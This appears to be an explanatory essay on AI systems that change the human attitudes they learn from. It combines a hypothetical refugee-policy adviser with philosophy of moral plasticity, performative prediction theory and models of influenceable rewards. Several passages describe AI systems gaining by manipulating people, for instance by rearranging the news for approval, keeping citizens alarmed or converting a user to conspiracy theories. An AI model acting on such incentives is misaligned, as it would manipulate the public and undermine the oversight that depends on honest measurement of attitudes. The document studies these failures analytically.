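# AI systems that shape the conditions under which their learned values form

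## How an AI can change the attitudes it learns from

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what to pursue from human attitudes, choices or feedback. Programmers cannot write human values directly into a system because nobody has a complete statement of them. However, a system can learn from plentiful evidence of those values, such as surveys, votes, purchases and users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. The system's target is the set of attitudes that its designers mean it to follow.

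Learning and following people's attitudes is simplest when an AI system only observes people. A system that helps run a country can also change how safe people are, how safe they feel and what they know, and those conditions affect whom they care about. The system may then alter the attitudes it is supposed to follow, which makes it unclear what following them means.

### An adviser on refugees

Suppose a government consults an AI adviser on refugee policy and wants the policy to reflect how much citizens care about refugees. The adviser estimates this from opinion surveys, letters to ministers and charitable giving, and concludes that the average citizen gives a refugee's interests about 40% of the weight of a fellow citizen's. It then recommends how strictly to police the border, where to spend money on jobs, and which stories the public news service should put at the top of its app. Ministers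 mostly follow its advice. A year later, the adviser makes a new estimate from people who have spent that year living under the policies it recommended.

The result is a feedback loop. The adviser estimates citizens' concern for refugees from data that reflects their attitudes, and uses the estimate to form its advice. The advice changes the conditions in which citizens live, and those conditions change the attitudes reflected in the next round of data. If the estimate has dropped to 30%, the adviser will recommend doing less for refugees, and conditions will change again.

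Politicians who govern by opinion poll are in a similar loop, but an AI adviser could run it faster and across more policies at once. The adviser also differs from a politician in that its behaviour comes from training. If its developers train it on how well its advice matches the attitudes they measure afterwards, training will favour whatever produces a match, including changing the attitudes.

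The adviser influences attitudes through three channels. Actual threat is the real risk of harms such as crime, disease, or losing a job or a flat to someone else. Felt security is how safe people believe they are. Information is what they come to believe about refugees and the state of the country. These can easily change independently. Armed patrols outside a reception centre may reduce crime and still frighten the neighbours, and a news app can convince its readers that the streets are dangerous without changing how safe they are. Employment policy works through more than one channel, since a jobs programme eases real competition for work and may also make people with steady wages feel less threatened by newcomers.

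### Why conditions would change whom people care about

The feedback loop works only if safety and information affect moral concern. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue on evolutionary grounds that they do. Buchanan and Powell distinguish inclusive concern, which extends to outsiders, from exclusive concern, which people largely keep for their own group. Their opponents, whom they call evoconservatives, hold that evolution adapted humans to life in small rival groups and so tightly limited how far concern can spread.

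Buchanan and Powell compare exclusive morality to "flea armor". Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if the young fleas detect chemical traces of predators in the water. Armor slows a flea down and uses energy, so a lineage that grows it only where predators are likely does better than one that always or never grows it. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, an evolved capacity to develop different traits in response to different cues from the environment. On Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis, exclusive morality develops when people detect cues that in the distant past reliably accompanied attack, exploitation, competition or disease from other groups. But a group that is hostile to all strangers loses trade, marriage partners and allies, and gets into more fights. Groups that could shift between hostility and cooperation as circumstances changed would therefore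 have outdone groups capable only of hostility.

The paper first describes the mechanism as a toggle, then allows that a dial may be more accurate, because a morality can be more or less inclusive, and inclusive in some respects while exclusive in others. It adds that safety makes room for inclusive concern without guaranteeing it, and that favouritism towards one's own group varies less with circumstances than hostility towards others does. In the refugee case, less fear might end attacks on hostels but leave citizens as unwilling as before to pay for refugees' schooling. An adviser that measured only hostility would overestimate how much attitudes had changed.

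They therefore describe inclusive morality as a "luxury good", which becomes widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of early human life. Their main historical example is the British campaign against slavery, which succeeded in a society that was richer and safer than ever before and had cheap print, wide literacy, some freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

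Buchanan and Powell's evidence is broad and mostly indirect. They cite work by the evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that across cultures ethnocentric and xenophobic attitudes are associated with high levels of infectious disease. They also cite correlations between severe economic downturns and racist behaviour. Finally, they draw on experiments by Joseph Henrich and collaborators with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum with a stranger and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tended to treat the stranger much more fairly than people from societies without such markets.

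All this fits the hypothesis, but health, wealth, markets and public order tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell from comparisons between whole societies which of them is responsible. Buchanan and Powell say that nobody knows the exact developmental pathway from cue to moral response. For their purpose it is enough that some such pathway exists. But anyone trying to predict what the refugee adviser would do to public opinion needs to know which conditions change people's concern, by how much, and after what delay. The delay could be long. Buchanan and Powell point to the American South, where a culture of honour that suited livestock herders in lawless country has outlasted the circumstances that made it useful.

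The hypothesis also holds that exclusive attitudes depend on the threat people perceive, so false beliefs can trigger them. This matters at least as much for an AI adviser as the rest of the hypothesis. Buchanan and Powell write that leaders can exploit this by making the environment dangerous, for instance by provoking a war that destroys public health and peaceful trade, or by persuading enough people that it already is. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats, and a manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule with the proviso that it applied only to racial comrades. A footnote in Hanno Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) adds that belief seems to be the condition that counts, because exclusive attitudes may not appear if circumstances are harsh but people somehow fail to notice.

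If that is right, the three channels are not parallel, because actual threat affects moral concern mainly through what people notice and feel, and information can produce the same feeling without any threat. An adviser that controlled only the news could change attitudes about as effectively as one that controlled the border, and probably with less effort.

An AI would find it easier to reduce people's concern for outsiders than to increase it. Buchanan and Powell draw on work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie on a common error in which people hear of one dangerous act by a member of another group and conclude that the whole group is dangerous. People do not generalise in the same way from a good deed. This may be because mistaking an enemy for a friend could once be fatal, while mistaking a friend for an enemy only meant a missed opportunity. So one report of a stabbing by a refugee may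 shift concern further than one report of a rescue. Information can also work in favour of outsiders. British abolitionists sent artists onto slave ships to draw the conditions on board, and arranged speaking tours for freed slaves, whose public arguments contradicted the claim that Africans lacked reason. Neither technique depended on making the British public feel safer, though Buchanan and Powell think such techniques work on a large scale only among people who are already fairly secure.

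### What the critics dispute

Sauer objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the evoconservatives. The places that most need inclusive concern are poor and violent, and on Buchanan and Powell's own account it is least likely to develop there. So the evoconservatives are right about the places that matter most. Sauer proposes to rely less on people's sympathy. Part of his remedy is to redirect disgust, which he thinks culture can do far more easily than it can redirect empathy. The larger part is to build institutions that get people to cooperate without requiring them to care about each other. A market, for example, lets millions of strangers cooperate to produce a pen without needing to feel any benevolence towards one another.

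The book already answers part of this. Buchanan and Powell count markets and security arrangements among the things that make inclusion possible, and they argue that harsh conditions and exclusive attitudes reinforce each other until an innovation in farming, medicine or institutions breaks the cycle. Sauer accepts that the cycle can be broken if something other than inclusive attitudes can start the process. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about where reformers should put their effort. Sauer's objection doesn't refute the existence of the cycle, because it assumes that concern shrinks under harsh conditions.

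Institutions can make it harder to learn people's values from their choices. If people deal fairly with strangers because the market rewards it, an AI system may wrongly infer that they care about those strangers.

Ellen Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, thinks Buchanan and Powell still treat too much of morality as innate. Ethnocentrism appears at about the age of three, so children have plenty of time to learn it from being raised by relatives in segregated societies, or from sermons and team sports. Clarke also doubts the comparison between exclusive morality and the water flea's armor. The armor is determined during a short period early in life and then stays fixed, and she suggests that a better comparison would be to something that can switch on and off throughout a lifetime.

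The speed of the refugee adviser's loop depends on whether childhood fixes people's concern. If it does, a year of alarming news will barely change adults' survey answers, and the effects will appear a generation later, when nobody is likely to trace them to the adviser. If concern stays adjustable, the loop could complete a cycle within months. Buchanan and Powell write of groups shifting both within and across generations, which is consistent with either.

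Like Buchanan and Powell, the philosopher Kim Sterelny rejects the evoconservative view, but in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?* (2019) he gives a different account of where moral thinking and its plasticity come from. According to Clarke, he argued in earlier work that adults organise the next generation's learning environment so thoroughly that children reliably develop morally without inheriting morality genetically. On that view, an adviser might change citizens' concern more through schools and children's media than through crime rates. Sterelny also objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who think that obligations really are exclusive and depend on relationships.

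In *Reply to Comments* (2019), Buchanan and Powell respond to the journal symposium to which Clarke and Sterelny contributed, accepting some of the criticisms but denying that any of them undermines the core thesis. Their book had already given them a fallback by saying that the case against the evoconservatives requires only a flexible capacity for moral response, whether or not evolution selected for the flexibility. That capacity is also enough for the feedback loop, which will run if living people's concern shifts with their conditions, whatever the origin of the shift.

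### Which attitudes the system should follow

Designers can have the adviser target either expressed or counterfactual attitudes. Expressed attitudes are what people say, choose or approve under their actual conditions. An adviser with this target follows the 40% figure, then the 30% figure after a frightening year. Counterfactual attitudes are what people would think under other specified conditions, such as being secure and well informed. An adviser with this target can disregard a scare as long as the scare doesn't change what citizens would think under those conditions. This seems to break the loop, but the adviser still has to infer those attitudes from people it has already influenced.

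The plasticity hypothesis makes the choice of conditions important. If Buchanan and Powell are right, security is one of the causes of inclusive concern, so asking what citizens would think if they were secure already favours an inclusive answer. A designer could instead use the no-AI baseline, which is how attitudes would have developed if the system had done nothing. In a poor border town with a recent history of violence, that baseline may be sharply exclusive, while the attitudes people would hold if they were secure and informed may be generous. Two designers who both reject expressed attitudes as a guide could therefore build advisers that give opposite advice.

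Sterelny's complaint applies here, because someone who believes that people owe more to their own group will see no reason to think the generous answer is truer. Buchanan and Powell warn against assuming that greater inclusion is always better. They also say they have avoided suggesting that an elite should take it upon itself to guide humanity towards moral progress. An AI adviser with a theory of moral development would be much like that elite.

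### Three ways for the loop to go wrong

A target is self-fulfilling when the system's own actions make it true of people, so that later data seem to confirm it. For example, the adviser wrongly estimates citizens' concern for refugees at 20% and recommends sealed camps and daily bulletins about crime near them. A year later, the citizens are frightened and their concern really is 20%. Beliefs about threat have also fulfilled themselves without AI. Buchanan and Powell describe how the fascist powers of the 1930s, convinced that nations were locked in a struggle for survival, wrecked the institutions for peaceful cooperation and so brought about a world closer to the one they had imagined. A related danger is lock-in, where attitudes or behaviour stay fixed at an earlier state that people might otherwise have left.

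An unstable target keeps moving, or swings between extremes, because the system acts on it. For example, when people's concern for refugees is high, the adviser recommends admitting more than the towns can house. The crowding frightens people, their concern collapses, and the border closes. After some calm years, concern returns to its original level. Delays like those in the American South would make such swings more likely, because an adviser that doesn't yet see attitudes change may keep recommending the same policy.

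An influence incentive exists when a system scores higher by changing people's attitudes than by leaving them alone. For example, an adviser that scores well when citizens approve of refugee policy may gain more from rearranging the news than from improving the policy. The other two failures can happen without this incentive, through error or bad timing. An influence incentive comes from how the system is scored, so better estimates of what citizens think would not remove it.

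No single method reaches every part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| Whether answers and choices reveal what people care about | Experiments and surveys on people |
| How a system turns data into an estimate, and whether training rewards influence | Studies of systems in training |
| Whether a system's output changes what people see, do and feel | Studies of systems in use |
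| Whether threat, felt security and information change moral concern | Experiments and surveys on people |
| Whether repeated rounds settle, swing or confirm an error | Mathematical models |
| Which attitudes deserve to be the target | Philosophical argument |

Evidence on the right timescale is hardest to get for people. An experimenter can show volunteers a threatening story, or tell them that machines will take their jobs, and measure their concern for outsiders an hour later. But nobody can randomly assign children to a safe or a dangerous upbringing, so the version of the hypothesis closest to the water flea must rely on comparisons between societies and generations. A mathematical model can simulate the loop for any number of rounds, but the modeler must first assume how strongly people respond to each change in their conditions.

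## Mathematical models of learning from people the system changes

A mathematical model of the refugee adviser's loop can show whether the adviser's estimate of citizens' concern eventually stops changing. Every new survey would then match the estimate. This could be because the adviser had learned how concerned citizens were, but it could also be because the adviser had shifted their concern to wherever its estimate happened to be.

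### A worked illustration

This illustration uses made-up numbers. Let x be citizens' average concern for outsiders, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as for fellow citizens). Each year the adviser measures x and fits policy to it, the policy changes how secure people are, and concern moves to

next x = 0.5 + k(x − 0.5)

Concern ranges from 0 to 1, and any result outside that range is set to the nearer limit. k measures how strongly the AI's response feeds back through security. If k is positive, inclusive policy makes people more secure and so more inclusive, and if k is negative, it provokes fear. If k is 0, the adviser has no effect and concern stays at 0.5, so 0.5 is the no-AI baseline here.

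With k = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.6, concern is 0.1 above the middle. Half of 0.1 is 0.05, so the next value is 0.55. Repeating this step gives the first column of results, rounded to three decimals.

| Round | k = 0.5, start 0.6 | k = 1.5, start 0.6 | k = 1.5, start 0.4 | k = −1.5, start 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
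| 3 | 0.513 | 0.838 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.502 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by k, so the distance shrinks if k is between −1 and 1. If k is outside that range, the distance grows until concern hits a limit. With k = −1.5, concern never settles, so the adviser has an unstable target.

With k = 1.5, the adviser's estimate stays the same from round 4 on, and each survey confirms it. Yet the same citizens, following the same rule, end up caring about outsiders fully or not at all, depending on which side of the middle they began. A survey error can determine which outcome occurs, making the target self-fulfilling. Suppose true concern is 0.52 but the first survey gives 0.48, and policy follows the survey. True concern is then 0.47 the next year, and even if every later survey is exact, it reaches 0 in the eighth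 year.

The illustration gives no reason to expect any particular k. It also leaves out delays and differences between people.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when he argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces sociologists' work on the problem back to Robert Merton in 1948.

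Two studies from 1954 partly answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Because the outcome varies continuously, it traces an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, and any such line must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

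In the illustration, the line crosses the diagonal at 0.5 whatever k is, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct even when k = −1.5. But with that k, an adviser that starts at 0.6 and keeps re-estimating never reaches 0.5, so repeated learning can miss a correct forecast. There can also be several correct forecasts. When k = 1.5, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true.

Jordan (1980) later narrowed the result in *On the predictability of economic events*, finding that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held, in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

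### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their main device is the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the data that people would generate if that model were in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error, or loss, of model θ on data D. A model can then meet either of two standards:

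- θ is *performatively stable* if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

Stability and optimality differ only in the last term. The test for stability evaluates each rival on people as the current model has changed them, while the test for optimality evaluates each rival on people as that rival would change them. Developers who retrain a stable model on fresh data get the same model back. They can check stability with the data they have, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would have responded to models that nobody deployed.

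Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model. The curvature γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and the smoothness β is how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes. The condition requires people to react weakly enough that each retraining corrects more than it disturbs. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the illustration, if the adviser minimises squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of k, so k must lie between −1 and 1.

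Above the threshold there is no such guarantee. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable point exists, and repeated retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A government would face a similar cycle if it opened the border whenever estimated concern reached one half, and doing so frightened everyone.

Applying the theorem requires a limit on how strongly people respond to the system. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they chose the rules for how the simulated applicants would react. Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis suggests whether security raises or lowers concern, but not by how much, so it cannot be used to determine which side of the theorem's threshold a refugee adviser would be on.

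### How a stable model can be a bad one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a problem can have more than one stable point, as in the illustration when k = 1.5.

A stable point can even have the highest performative risk, meaning the largest error on the data that a model itself brings about. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which this happens for ε between γ/2β and γ/β. Retraining still converges when ε is below γ/β, so in this example it reliably leads to the worst model. The example shows only that convergence is not evidence of quality. Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that under some further conditions stable and optimal points lie close together, with a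 gap proportional to ε.

Accuracy is no better as evidence. Perdomo proves that when predictions affect outcomes but not people's other characteristics, a learner can always find predictions that match the results, however people react. Those predictions may still explain none of the differences between people. Suppose a citizen's chance of supporting refugee admissions becomes whatever figure the adviser publishes for that citizen. If the adviser publishes 50% for everyone, about half will support admissions, so the figure will be right but useless for telling supporters from opponents. If the adviser instead publishes 100% for some citizens and 0% for the rest, it will be right about every one of them, even if it chose who got which figure at random.

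The match between this adviser's forecasts and the survey results provides no information about what citizens cared about beforehand. An outsider who saw only the forecasts and the results would think the adviser was an excellent observer who had no influence on citizens.

### Why the optimal model may make people easier to predict

Performative optimality at least takes the system's influence into account. But it scores a model by its error, and there are two ways to reduce error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them as follows, where φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement:

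Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how poorly the new model fits people as they are, and reducing it is called learning. The bracketed term measures how much the model's error rises or falls because people change in response to it, and reducing that term is called steering.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how forecasts can steer the opinions they predict. The original uses biased coins, which are replaced here with citizens and invented numbers. Without a forecast, 70% of townspeople and 30% of country people support a refugee programme. An adviser forecasts each group's support, and the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. A forecast above or below 50% moves actual support in the same direction by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%.

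The stable model forecasts that 75% of people in the towns will say yes, and 75% do, because 70% plus a fifth of 25 points is 75%. In the country, the forecast and the actual rate are both 25%. Since the forecasts match the actual rates exactly, the average squared error of 0.1875 comes entirely from not knowing which individuals will say yes.

The optimal model forecasts about 83% and 17%, and actual support is about 77% and 23%. Both forecasts are off by nearly seven points, but the average squared error is lower, at 0.183, because the exaggerated forecasts push each group closer to unanimity, and a more unanimous group is easier to predict. For people as they were under the stable model, the same forecasts would have scored 0.194, which is worse. The forecasts also drive town and country further apart, although the score does not reward division itself.

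So the adviser has an incentive to influence people even though its designers asked only for accuracy. Rewards for approval or engagement can create stronger incentives. How much an adviser can gain from influencing people depends on its power over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as how much a firm's possible actions could change people's data on average, and show that under suitable conditions it limits what the firm can gain by steering people. A firm with no performative power can only fit its predictions to people as they are. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power, the ability to personalise predictions increases it, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A government's only adviser on refugees is closer to the monopoly.

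### Stability when nothing limits people's response

Until recently, guarantees of stability mostly depended on limits such as ε < γ/β. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed these limits by letting the system choose at random among several models. Their theorem covers any no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm updates its model every round, and its total error exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the system saves the model from every round and picks one at random for each use, the mixture becomes stable as the rounds accumulate, meaning that no single alternative would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. This holds for any distribution map, including one with sudden jumps.

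The proof works because online algorithms already keep regret low even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A public that reacts to the model can't cause more regret than such an opponent could.

One no-regret method is to refit to all past data instead of only the latest. In the illustration, the adviser's estimate becomes the average of every survey so far, while concern responds to the estimate by the same formula as before. With k = −1.5 and a first estimate of 0.6, the estimates run 0.6, 0.35, 0.538, 0.506, 0.502 and settle at 0.5, so averaging stops the swings. With k = 1.5, they run 0.6, 0.65, 0.688, 0.719 and rise slowly towards 1, while from a start at 0.4 they fall slowly towards 0. Both end points satisfy the theorem, and which one the estimates approach still depends on the starting point.

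The mixture can be stable even if people never settle. Farina and Perdomo return to the example in which the outcome jumps between 0 and 1 as the prediction crosses one half. An algorithm that refits to all past data moves ever closer to predicting one half, and the resulting mixture is stable and, in this case, also optimal. But the average outcome stays near one half only if both zeros and ones keep occurring. The adviser's estimate would be steady while the public kept switching between full concern and none.

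Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on every model deployed so far. This suits moral attitudes better, since those attitudes may change slowly. In this setting, the theorem guarantees that no fixed model would have done better on average over the whole history. They say that stable models need not be optimal, and they leave open which conditions would make them so. The comparison also scores rival models only on the answers of people who have lived under the adviser, so a good result cannot show what those people would have cared about without the adviser.

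An adviser has a harder task than prediction when each policy it chooses changes the situation in which it chooses the next. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies such systems and finds that random mixtures of policies no longer suffice. Without assumptions about how the environment responds, they reach only local stability, which roughly means that no small change of policy looks worthwhile in the situations that the current policies lead to. Mandal constructs a case in which local stability holds exactly, yet for every mixture some quite different policy would do better by a margin that does not shrink to zero. Local stability gives little weight to situations that the system rarely enters. For example, an adviser that had always kept the border closed could be locally stable and have almost no information about how citizens would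 feel with it open.

### Looking for a part that the system does not influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful. Hardt assumes that whatever the system predicts has some component, perhaps a small one, that does not depend on the model. Hardt calls it a stable signal. On a video site it might be a video's quality, while the rest of its watch time comes from how prominently the site displays it. Each retraining then gives

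next prediction = stable signal + feedback × current prediction

Plain retraining converges only if the feedback is between −1 and 1, the same limits as for k. But if the developers add a large enough penalty for extreme predictions, retraining converges for positive feedback of any strength, and the result is proportional to the stable signal. With such a penalty, the system ends up ranking by quality even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and only 10% on quality.

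Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback before the system settles. In the second column of the table, concern rose from 0.6 to 0.65 to 0.725. The changes are 0.05 and 0.075, and their ratio, 1.5, is k. The resting point is then (0.65 − 1.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 1.5) = 0.5. Three surveys would have been enough to find both the adviser's influence and the no-AI baseline while concern was still far from 1. This method needs exact surveys and a constant k. Hardt shows that if the feedback or the signal drifts over time, successive changes no longer isolate the feedback.

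It is less clear that moral concern has a stable signal than that videos have quality. If concern depends on security, and the adviser's policies determine much of people's security, the part of concern that the adviser cannot influence may be small. That part may also consist of attitudes left over from earlier dangers. With the penalty in place, the method alone recovers proportions but not levels. It could show that citizens care more about refugees from neighboring countries than about those from far away, without showing how much they care about either.

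### When the model and the preferences change together

On the human side, most of these models include changes in the data but not changes in the people themselves. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for how people's preferences change. For example, a government news app might write its own stories about refugees. Readers would pick the ones they like, the next version of the app would train on those picks, and readers would gradually come to prefer the sort of story they keep seeing.

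The first rule updates the model:

item's new share = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its old share × H

An item is one kind of output, such as one type of story. The fraction η is how much of the training data comes from users' picks, and the rest comes from a fixed set of reference data. H is the factor by which selection multiplies an item's share, and it is larger for items that fit users' current preferences better. The second rule updates the users:

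new preferences = (1 − drift rate) × old preferences + drift rate × average features of the model's new output

Selection compounds quickly, even if preferences stay fixed. Suppose two kinds of story start with equal shares of the output, and readers slightly prefer one, by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If readers choose from many candidates, and their preferences affect their choices as strongly as those of the simulated users in the paper's main experiments, the preferred kind makes up 73% of the output after one round and 88% after two.

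Without reference data (η = 1), there is an equilibrium for each item in which that item takes over completely. With ten kinds of story, there are ten possible end states, and in each the app writes only one kind and readers want only that kind. Wei and colleagues prove that if both the output and the preferences start close enough to one item, that item takes over. This is a form of lock-in, like the k = 1.5 case but with more than two possible end states.

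Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, and so a small enough η, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the model and its users approach it from any start. This condition is very strict. Even if users choose almost at random, it requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set. If they choose as sharply as in the experiments, their picks could make up only about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues point out that their constants are worst cases and that a larger η can work in practice, but support for that has to come from the experiments.

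In the main experiments, an image generator was retrained for 20 rounds on pictures from ten classes. Each round it produced 10,000 images, and a simulated user selected 5,000 of them. With no reference data and a user who initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training set was reference data, an even mix of real pictures from the ten classes, the classes stayed roughly equal whichever preference the user began with.

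These runs are better evidence about the model than about the users. At the drift rate used, 0.01, preferences cover at most 18% of the distance to their new target in 20 rounds, so the airplane runs mostly show a model adapting to a strong preference that was there from the start. When the reference data kept the output balanced, the two simulated users ended about as far apart as they began, one still wanting airplanes and the other cats. The output had stabilised because the training data largely did not reflect their preferences. Wei and colleagues also varied the drift rate and found that it mainly changed how fast preferences moved and did not prevent lock-in.

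Wei and colleagues assume that preferences drift steadily towards whatever the model produces. They cite studies in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but the steady drift is their own simplification. It leaves out people who react against what they see, and anything like fear or security.

The reference data also affect the outcome. Wei and colleagues treat this as an advantage and offer a method for choosing reference data that keep chosen features in the final output at the lowest cost. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images. All four fell short when an even reference mixture supplied half of the training data. A mixture designed to meet the 8% targets did so for all four while supplying only a third of the training data, at a slightly higher cost.

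Moral concern has no neutral equivalent of an even mixture. Surveys from before the adviser existed would keep its target near the attitudes of that year, including any that citizens would have outgrown. Answers from secure, well-informed people would, if Buchanan and Powell are right, pull the target towards inclusion. Hardt shows that even a small constant share of fresh real data eventually draws a language model back to its source if the source stays fixed, but fresh surveys don't meet that condition because citizens change over years under the adviser's policies. Whoever picks the reference data therefore partly determines what the adviser later reports as the citizens' own view.

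## What a system gains by changing expressed attitudes

If designers score a system only on its predictions, it gains by changing people in ways that make them easier to predict. If they score it on people's approval, it can gain more directly, by changing what people approve of.

### A model in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a system that acts one step at a time. An MDP lists the possible states of the world and the actions the system can take, and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over its horizon, the number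 of steps it plans for.

An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function, but in a Dynamic Reward MDP the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which Carroll and colleagues write as θ. This state covers everything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. R(θ, step t) is the score a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t. Someone's past, present and future selves may all score the same step differently, and the model does not specify whose score the system should use.

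Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a no-AI baseline, which they model as inaction, a policy of doing nothing at every step. A policy influences a person if it changes the course their cognitive states would have followed under inaction, or the odds of the possible courses. An influence incentive exists if every policy with the highest expected score influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so a system rewarded only for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people.

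In the main example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step if it shows them, and returns to his original state if it does nothing.

| | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step according to how he feels at that step. The first conspiracy theory the system shows him then scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, showing him one at every step totals 0, while doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting Bob gives the system a higher total when there are at least three steps. Before he is converted, Bob would object to the plan, because he scores conspiracy theories at −100 even for times when he would believe them.

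Carroll and colleagues also use the numbers from Bob's case for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who think original Bob should decide would side with energised Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the model can give priority to original Bob's preferences in one and energised Diana's in the other. The system's designer has to decide on other grounds which influence is legitimate.

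### A population kept in alarm

Carroll and colleagues expect the model to extend to the combined preferences of a society, so Bob's numbers can also describe a country. Suppose the refugee adviser runs the public news app and chooses each year between ordinary news and daily bulletins about danger. Calm citizens score a year of ordinary news at 10 and a year of bulletins at −100. A year of bulletins leaves them alarmed. Alarmed citizens want warnings, so they score another year of bulletins at 100. They score a year of ordinary news at −100 because they suspect the government of hiding something, but by the end of that year they are calm again.

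The government could build a target from citizens' expressed attitudes in at least four ways. In the table, θ(t) is citizens' state in year t, and H is the horizon in years.

| Target | What the adviser maximises | If citizens start calm | If citizens start alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Total of R(θ(t), step t) | Alarms them if H is 3 or more | Keeps them alarmed |
| Final | Total of R(θ(H), step t) | Alarms them | Keeps them alarmed |
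| Initial | Total of R(θ(0), step t) | Leaves them calm | Keeps them alarmed |
| Myopic | R(θ(t), step t) for the current year only | Leaves them calm | Keeps them alarmed |

An adviser pursuing any of the four targets would keep a frightened population frightened, though two of the targets would never have led it to frighten people in the first place. If Buchanan and Powell are right that perceived threat narrows moral concern, citizens would also care less about refugees while the bulletins lasted. This would be a side effect of giving alarmed people the news they want, and the adviser would gain nothing from it.

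These results depend on alarmed citizens liking the bulletins that alarm them. Suppose instead that they hate bulletins as much as calm citizens do, and are so relieved when the bulletins stop that they score the first quiet year at 150. Keeping them permanently alarmed would no longer benefit the adviser. But under the real-time target, a year of bulletins followed by a quiet year totals 50, while two ordinary years total 20. The adviser would therefore alternate between scaring citizens and reassuring them, which makes the target unstable. If citizens scored the quiet year at less than 120, the adviser would do best to leave them alone. Predicting what a real adviser would do therefore requires knowing both what frightens people and what they approve of once they are frightened.

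### Scores from the moment, and scores from the end

The real-time target is appealing because the person living through each moment scores it. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. These recommenders come close to the real-time target when they add up clicks as users make them.

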